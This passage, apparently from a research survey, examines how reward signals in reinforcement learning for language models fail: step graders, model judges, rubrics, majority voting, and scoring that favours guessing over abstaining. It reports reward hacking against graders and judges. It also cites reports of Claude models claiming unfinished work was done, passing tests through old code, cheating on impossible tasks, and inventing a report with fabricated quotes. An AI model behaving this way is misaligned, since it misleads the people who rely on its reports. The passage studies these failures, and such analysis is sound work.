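Accurate verdicts on answers raised the scores of the two base models by 13.5 and 19.8 points, and adding information about the first mistake raised them by a further 1.7 and 1.4 points. This second gain was sometimes larger when the models had many attempts at each problem. With that information, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of recent AIME problems at least once in 128 tries, compared with 53.3% after GRPO. Coarse feedback therefore causes some of these models' errors, but on these tests it accounts for only a small part of the errors that remained after GRPO. With a more accurate process reward model, the measured share might have been larger.

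These scores also count only final answers, so it is not clear how much the method reduced invalid steps. The method looks for mistakes only in solutions with wrong final answers, so right answers reached through bad reasoning received full reward, as in GRPO.

### How step graders fail

Even people find it difficult to label steps correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's set of 800,000 are wrong. Grading every step also creates many more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 79% of flawless thirty-step solutions.

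A grader may also work only on problems like those it learned from. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models generally failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. Language models prompted to critique each step did better. This is a serious weakness because a grader is most useful on problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

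Training a policy against the grader makes the problem worse because it encourages reward hacking. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the increase in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing should not change whether a step is valid, so much of the increase came from style. The experiment used GRPO, the setting where a better grader is supposed to help.

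A single reward for a whole response can waste training, and it can also make a model much less accurate. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) warns that a policy can exploit systematic flaws in a process reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model to reward whole responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's final-answer accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

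In the interview with Patel, Karpathy describes a more extreme example, in which a policy trained against a language-model judge suddenly began to receive perfect scores for solutions that started sensibly and then turned into strings of "dhdhdhdh". Developers can add such responses to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weaknesses. He thinks training against a model judge might work for ten or twenty steps but not for hundreds. DeepSeek's proof results suggest that he is too pessimistic about cases where developers keep retraining the verifier and experts check the final proofs.

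Even the method that rewards good openings ran into this problem. The policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more rewarded text before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced the incentive by not rewarding the last part of each good opening, a stretch as long as the question. The policy then used far fewer steps.

The more successful methods limit the grader's role. Liu and colleagues use it only to distinguish among wrong solutions, and Agrawal and colleagues avoided the hacking by using it only when every response in a group fails. In both cases, a wrong solution with well-graded steps cannot receive as much reward as a correct one.

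Another approach replaces the learned grader with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes solutions built from small operations with declared input and output types, so that a computer can check each step without step labels. Type checking removes the grader's guesswork but checks much less than a mathematician would, because a step that should return a whole number can pass with the wrong one.

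### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal proof languages such as Lean give the most accurate feedback on steps. If a proof contained two sign errors that cancelled, the kernel, the small program that checks each step, would still reject the first false equation. A policy also can't get an argument accepted by changing its style.

But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and a small mistake in translating the original problem into Lean can change what the proof establishes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A statement can also include conditions that no number satisfies, which makes it true but empty. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The defects included empty statements, which make a model's score too high, and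 unprovable ones, which make it too low.

Automatic translation is a weak point for training as well. One system in the survey translates a model's most common answer into Lean and uses that answer as the answer key only if the system can prove the formal statement. Only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. Policies trained this way still scored about as well as those trained with correct answer keys, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison. But the Lean proof checked only the answer, not the policy's own reasoning in ordinary language.

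Lean's feedback also doesn't measure progress. The kernel accepts every valid step in a proof attempt, including steps that don't help prove the theorem. Lightman and colleagues' human labelers made this distinction by marking a correct step as positive if it advanced the solution and neutral if it did not. A policy rewarded for each step that Lean accepts could accumulate unlimited reward by proving trivial facts. Rewarding only the complete proof is safer, but it brings back the problem of a single verdict for a long chain.

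In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Only some of the manuscripts include Lean proofs. When there is a Lean proof, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. Otherwise they have to check the argument line by line, which is the same slow work that makes human step labels so expensive to collect for training.

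## Tasks without a reliable check

Even proofs are easier to grade than a research plan or a strategy memo, because experts may disagree about what a good plan or memo looks like. According to the scarcity argument, this difference matters because training improves whatever the reward measures. Accurate rewards are easy to produce mainly in mathematics and programming, so models should improve fastest on those tasks and make most of their remaining errors on other tasks.

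### Wei's rule

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as sudoku. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to solve. Some are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a new diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it works for most people would take years.

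Wei's rule is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
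5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he grants that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Past benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks and provide little evidence of how fast AI would have improved on them.

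Checkable tasks also have advantages unrelated to rewards. Wei's first property, agreement about what counts as good, gives a task a clear goal, which also helps a model that learns by imitation. Mathematics and programming also have huge collections of worked solutions for pretraining. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining gained nearly three times as much as a Llama model from equally accurate rewards. Comparing mathematics with essay writing therefore cannot separate the effect of the reward from these other advantages.

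The rule's second part is also hard to refute. A computer can instantly check the prime factors of an enormous number by multiplying them, but reinforcement learning can't begin if the policy never finds them. If AI fails at such a task, a defender of the rule can always say the task was impossible.

Wei's essay suggests a better test. He points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem. Researchers can therefore train a model on the same problems with and without the key, which changes the reward but not the data or the goal. The majority-voting experiments described below do roughly this.

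### Unfinished work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, often with little supervision. The models skipped parts of the work, claimed to have finished, and played down problems. They did this mostly on large or unusual tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

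In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one job while another waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described the old functions as a way to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

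Other copies of the model caught many such problems when he asked them to review the work, but they sometimes accepted a misleading write-up. He estimates that prompts and reviewers tailored to each problem fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

These are one experienced user's observations, mostly without counts. Greenblatt acknowledges that he uses the models in unusual ways that probably make the behavior more common. He also did not compare hard-to-check tasks with easy-to-check tasks of equal difficulty, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern.

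Greenblatt's explanation is an inference. He thinks graders of hard-to-check training tasks often rewarded work that looked complete, so training reinforced the appearance of success. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong makes the general argument that training can favor real success over apparent success only to the extent that the grader can tell them apart. Suppose a grader accepts thorough work 90% of the time and superficial work 88% of the time, and training subtracts 0.05 from the reward for thorough work because it is longer. Thorough work then earns 0.85 on average and superficial work 0.88, so training favors the superficial work.

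In a later copy of the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, another reader describes a small experiment that produced this kind of behavior. The policy played a game in which pairs of words had to appear in a common phrase, and a reward model judged the result. The policy learned to insist that its phrases were common even when they were not. Poor grading can therefore teach a model to oversell its work, but the experiment does not establish that poor grading caused the behavior Greenblatt saw in Claude.

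Greenblatt has doubts about his explanation. He does not know how much of the behavior would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks. In many cases, he could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or was not really trying. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its 200,000-token context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Training may have penalized long responses or cut them off, which would be a fault in the reward unrelated to how hard the work was to check.

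In his reply, Wei Dai stresses the difference between ability and effort. Even a model that tries its best may produce solutions to hard problems that look good to people and to itself but are wrong. Fixing the incentive to oversell would not remove those errors.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts were for tasks about as hard to check as his own, and as difficult for future models as his were for Opus. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

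Reports on other models are mixed. A reader who tried Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, found that it left less work unfinished. Another heavy user thought that GPT-5.2 had improved, GPT-5.3 was much worse, GPT-5.4 was somewhat better, and GPT-5.5 was worse again. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to earlier models'.

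*Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo*, a LessWrong post, relays more serious incidents from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. In one, a tool returned nothing, and Mythos Preview invented a report with quotes from named colleagues. Anthropic drew its examples from several versions of Mythos Preview, so they may not describe the final one. An employee of an AI lab replied to Greenblatt that the behavior was more common than he had thought, but seemed to come from learned habits, not a deliberate strategy. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these reports.

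### Judges in place of a checker

When no program can check a response, developers can ask another language model to judge it. Gupta and Joshi give a rough idea of how accurate the judge has to be, based on *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare the response with a reference answer. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

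The weaker judges may have done harm because their mistakes followed patterns that the policy could learn. Purely random errors would not explain the harm. If half the responses are correct, a judge with 81% accuracy has a J of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62, well above zero.

The two figures are not general thresholds either. If only 10% of responses are correct, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but gives the policy nothing to learn from. General-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on the benchmark's hard items, while the best systems lost 8. A judge that started at 95% and lost 20 points would fall below the accuracy that did harm. Judging would probably be harder without a reference answer.

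A stronger judge may also hide the problem from researchers. In a study of tasks without verifiable answers, policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. When the researchers used reasoning judges instead, the policy's responses also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to measure their real quality. The policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. On such tasks, a rising score may mean that the policy has become better at persuading judges, and researchers have no answer key to check this against.

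Some tasks have a known answer, but it can be phrased in too many ways for a program to recognize. For these, training can reward the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, one such reward would rank a randomly chosen correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model verifier. The method still gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference, and it can't be used when there is no reference answer.

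### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrower ones. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include asking about other symptoms and explaining when to call an ambulance. A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward depends on how many it meets.

Rubrics can fail because the judge marks a criterion incorrectly, or because the criteria do not capture what makes an answer good. A study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, found both problems in medicine. Measured against a panel of frontier models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that responses had not met and missed 6.8% of those they had. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited to the policy during training, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

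A judge with a low error rate can still be wrong about a large share of the criteria it newly credits. Suppose a policy fails 100 criteria, then learns to meet 15 of them. With the error rates above, the judge would correctly credit about 14 of the 15 and wrongly credit about 9 of the other 85, so around 39% of the new credits would be wrong.

If the policy had learned to meet only 5, the share would be about 68% with no change in the judge. The rise to 65% could therefore mean either that the policy had learned what fools the judge or that it was making fewer real improvements.

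With a strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow, and the policy learned to meet the rubric's criteria. But when other judges compared the responses without the rubric, they still preferred the base model's on 78.4% of prompts. Even a perfectly accurate judge can't fix this, because it only checks whether a response meets the criteria.

Better criteria do help. Policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical responses, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without those answers. In another study, incomplete rubrics reduced performance gradually, but reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. An incomplete rubric can therefore still be useful if it rewards the right things.

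Dividing a judgment into smaller parts does not always make it easy. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between about 56% and 85%, where guessing would give 50%. However, a judge that used checklists trained better policies than specialized reward models did, even though it ranked responses less accurately on RewardBench. This is another case in which a benchmark did not predict how useful the feedback would be.

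### Majority votes and self-confidence

Majority voting samples many answers to a question from the policy and rewards the responses that give the most common answer, so it needs no judge or reference answer. Most experiments with this method use mathematics problems and hide the answer key during training, so they come close to a controlled test of Wei's rule, which has not had one.

In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 math competition after training on the questions without the answers. At the start of training, the model's most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

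These figures are compatible because a weak model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose all 64 attempts at a problem are wrong, and the most common answer appears five times. Training wrongly rewards those five attempts and correctly rejects the other 59, so it scores 92% of the attempts correctly. But if the model had found the correct answer once, training would have rejected that too. On such a question, J is negative, as it is with a wrong answer key. The improvement probably came from questions where the most common answer was right and training made the model more consistent. It is uncertain how much of this improvement would carry over to new problems, partly because Qwen2.5-Math's original training data may have included some of the test questions.

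Longer training without a reliable check usually fails. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by He and colleagues in which every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of problems. Even the most stable settings failed by roughly step 1,000. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

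Voting rewards agreement among a policy's responses, and the simplest way to increase agreement is to give the same answer every time. As the responses become more alike, they make the same mistakes, and the vote provides less information about which answer is right.

A model's average score can hold steady or rise even as the model loses the ability to solve some problems. Across three models trained with majority voting, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. For example, a model might solve one problem 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, but give a particular wrong answer to the second more often than the right one. If training with majority voting moves these rates to 100% and 0%, the average rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

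Another method rewards the policy's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gives to the tokens it writes. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the model scored this confidence, and the policy learned to exploit it after about 100 steps. When the scorer changed along with the policy, training stayed stable for 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed. Rewarding confidence is particularly risky because it can directly encourage unsupported claims.

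### How much outside checking is enough

A small amount of reliable information can prevent much of this damage. In one study, having correct answers for 20% of the training problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The pipeline described earlier, which accepted a majority answer only after a Lean proof, did almost as well as training with full answer keys.

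Even an inaccurate verifier can help if it does not decide the answer alone. Another study used a tool-based verifier to give some votes extra weight, which can tip a close vote toward the right answer. Only 25–39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct, but policies trained with the weighted votes beat those trained with ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard the answers it rejected made the results worse, possibly because this removed some correct answers.

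These experiments support the scarcity argument better than comparisons between subjects do, because most of them change the source of the reward but keep the problems the same. They also count against a literal reading of Wei's rule, because if ease of training were proportional to verifiability, checking a fifth of the problems should not restore so much of what was lost.

How to use this remedy outside mathematics is less clear, because experts in other fields may not agree on the correct answer to even a fifth of the problems. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggests waiting before judging such work. A strategy memo may be impossible to judge on the day a model writes it but fairly easy six months later, once it is clear which of its predictions came true. This would provide some real information for training on hard-to-check work, but the feedback would arrive slowly and partly reflect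 luck.

### Whether good reasoning carries over

Scarce feedback would matter less if models applied the reasoning skills they learned on checkable tasks to all other tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the more than 20 reasoning models they examined did not transfer their gains in mathematics to other areas. But when they trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved performance in other areas, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged general abilities.

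Most of the other tasks also had checkable answers, so the study is better evidence about transfer between subjects than about tasks that nobody can grade reliably. But when Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics with clean rewards, its score on school science questions did not change. DeepSeek also found that models trained to give correct final answers often still wrote invalid proofs. If skill at finding answers does not fully carry over to proofs in the same subject, it is unlikely to carry over fully to research plans.

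*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence for a more useful kind of transfer. Its model became better at judging individual steps, although the training did not directly reward that skill.

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed barely to try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program could not help grade. In his Redwood Research post, he treats this as partly separate from overselling. In the LessWrong discussion, he adds that the behaviors models learn in training have turned out narrower and more tied to their context than he expected. If he is right, training on more mathematics will not help much with such tasks. But he thinks methods for making good behavior generalize could mostly solve the problem if the models are not deliberately working against their developers.

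### Buying more tasks with checks

Developers can also pay people to turn uncheckable work into checkable tasks. Specialist companies build training environments, which combine a task, a place to do it (such as a copy of a website or a software project), and a grader. *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (TechCrunch, 2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

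Outside researchers can rarely inspect the environments that labs buy, so most of what they know comes from public ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the automated search that found wrong fixes in SWE-bench Verified also found them for at least 25% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection of software-engineering environments. Another study used scripts to grade 13 frontier models on tasks that required tools. Individual models exploited flaws in the setup between 0% and 22.3% of the time.

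Some of these defects are cheap to repair. An automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. In the study with tools, more secure graders reduced the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models less successful. But these are software tasks, where a program can run and inspect the result. A grader for legal or medical work would often depend on a rubric and a model judge, so it could have all the problems described above.

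Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained models on such long, tool-based tasks and measured the effect of grader errors. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a reader's anecdote in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. At least a month before Greenblatt's post, a company that sold environments to Anthropic told this reader that Anthropic had introduced new rules to prevent some of the behavior the post describes. The same reader later found that Opus 4.7 left less work unfinished. Better environments may have caused that improvement, but the account is secondhand, and Anthropic could have changed many other things between the two models.

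## Scoring that rewards guessing

Even if developers could check every task perfectly, they would still have to decide how many points each verdict is worth. RLVR usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as FrontierMath does. Under this rule, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

Penalizing wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

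$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. Designers can set L to t/(1 − t) so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

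GRPO makes the ordinary rule even harsher on abstention because it compares responses with each other. For example, a group of eight responses might contain one that is right, four that are wrong, and three that say "I don't know".

| Response | Advantage with rewards of 1 and 0 | Advantage with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.54 |
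| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The ordinary rule gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, 0, so training discourages both equally. Abstaining becomes less likely whenever another response in the group is correct. If none is correct, every reward is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so no group ever makes abstaining more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewards of 1 and 0 quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while adding a penalty of 1 for wrong answers preserved a meaningful amount of it.

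### False statements from pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The first part of the explanation concerns how models imitate their training text, not how they are rewarded. Many people's birthdays appear only once in that text, and no pattern would let a model work out the others. Alan Turing found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of those in new text should be ones the model has never seen. A model that imitates the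 text well will state unfamiliar birthdays about that often, and most of them will probably be wrong, since only one of 365 dates is right for each person. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version also covers prompts and models that can say "I don't know".

A more general theorem covers other kinds of error. Any language model can also serve as a judge of statements, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

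$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta ,$$

where err is the share of false statements the model writes, and err_judge is its error rate as a judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. V and E are the sets of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text in one respect, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model can judge birthdays no better than a coin flip, err_judge is 0.5, so almost every birthday it writes must be wrong.

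The birthday theorem guarantees the 20% error rate only for very large datasets. Even with δ at zero, its correction terms reduce the guaranteed rate to about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. The theorem also applies only to models that still imitate their training text. It doesn't cover a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know", which would never hallucinate.

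This part of the explanation competes with the claim that feedback limits reasoning. A perfect verifier would reject every wrong birthday, but the model would still have no better date to give. Rewards can only train it to answer "I don't know".

Better reasoning does fix some errors from pretraining. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. Models process text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

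### Why accuracy scores preserve them

The second part is a version of the feedback explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers could train models to admit ignorance but have little reason to, because most benchmarks give no credit for it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score responses simply as right or wrong, and "I don't know" earns nothing on those nine.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about this work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned one point, a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini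 ahead.

However, benchmark scores are not training rewards. Kalai and colleagues reply that the scores still shape training indirectly, because developers use them to choose models, data and algorithms. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the rewards themselves.

The incentive also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. When answers are checked against a key and rewarded with 1 or 0, "probably 7" and "definitely 7" earn the same reward. Models may sound so sure partly because some human raters prefer confident answers.

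If incentives were the whole problem, telling a model about the penalty should fix it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. Their results appear in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table compares the models without and with the safeguard, then shows how stating a penalty of 1 changed the score when the safeguard was not used.

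| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with safeguard | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty improved every model's score without any training. But without the safeguard, all four models still scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher, so either the models' confidence was poorly calibrated or they answered even when it was too low.

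In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains well only when the prompt states the scoring rule would still guess in ordinary use.

### Unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning

Experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning give more direct evidence about rewards. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that have no answer because they are ambiguous or leave out necessary information. For example, a problem might ask when a train will arrive but give only its speed and not the distance. Ordinary reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refused such problems by more than 80%.

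When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This suggests that the choice of training problems contributed as much as the scoring rule to the loss of that ability. Refusing is never correct when every training problem has an answer, but it is the correct response to an unanswerable problem, so even a reward of 1 or 0 can teach it. Penalties are more useful for problems that have an answer the model can't find.

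The pattern extends beyond this dataset. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark called AbstentionBench, on which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. OpenAI saw a related change in GPT-4. The base model's probabilities for its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but reinforcement learning weakened this match.

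### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can state how confident it is in an answer, rather than only answering or abstaining. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

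Damani and colleagues subtracted this score from the ordinary reward:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2 ,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating q = p, and its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, it still pays to give the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

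The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They separately trained the model on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

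| Training | Accuracy on trained subject | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
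| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary training reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but apparently only because more of the model's answers were right. A model that was right 63% of the time and gave every answer 100% confidence would have an error of exactly 0.37, so the trained model apparently gave almost every answer 100% confidence. On other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose.

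The calibration reward fixed most of this overconfidence on HotpotQA, which removed many unsupported claims. However, about 38% of the answers were still wrong, slightly more than with the ordinary reward.

Only the model trained with the calibration reward practiced stating its confidence and analyzing its uncertainty, so the comparison also changed more than the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues partly separated these effects. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so the reward and the practice mattered much more than the prompt. But a separate classifier trained to predict which of the ordinary model's answers were right reached 0.07. Developers can therefore correct much of the overconfidence after training, though this requires running a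 second model.

### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler method is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer, with a small λ for homework help and a large one for medicine. At λ = 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.5 sets the threshold at 75%.

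This arithmetic assumes that training follows average rewards, but GRPO can depart from them. *KARL* (2026) describes policies that abstain more and more early in training until they abstain on everything. Groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions cause this shift. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the penalty makes no difference in these groups. With four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points or 0.1.

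Suppose the penalty is 1/9, which sets the threshold at 10%, and the policy's answers are right 20% of the time, so answering is the better choice. If four of the eight responses abstain, the other four are all wrong in 41% of groups. Averaged over all outcomes, each abstention still gets about +0.2, so training pushes the policy toward abstaining. Once every response abstains, the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the policy back toward answering.

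Even without this distortion, a fixed penalty can stop learning too early. With a penalty of 1, a policy that solves 30% of its problems should abstain on most of them, even though it might have learned to solve many of those if it had kept trying.

Training also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never samples it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an earlier study of abstention rewards had trouble with exploration on open-ended tasks. It also cautions that the gains in *TruthRL* depended on that project's data, optimization settings and model-based verifier, so they may not carry over to other training runs. Prompting a model to abstain, or filtering its answers afterwards, might work as well and cost much less.

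### Scores when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 update of its test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, or about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered incorrectly on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong overall.

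Which model looks better therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the same responses would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 45 and Fable 5.1 a score of about 2. In spring 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of 20, against 33 for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5.1 and the leader now.

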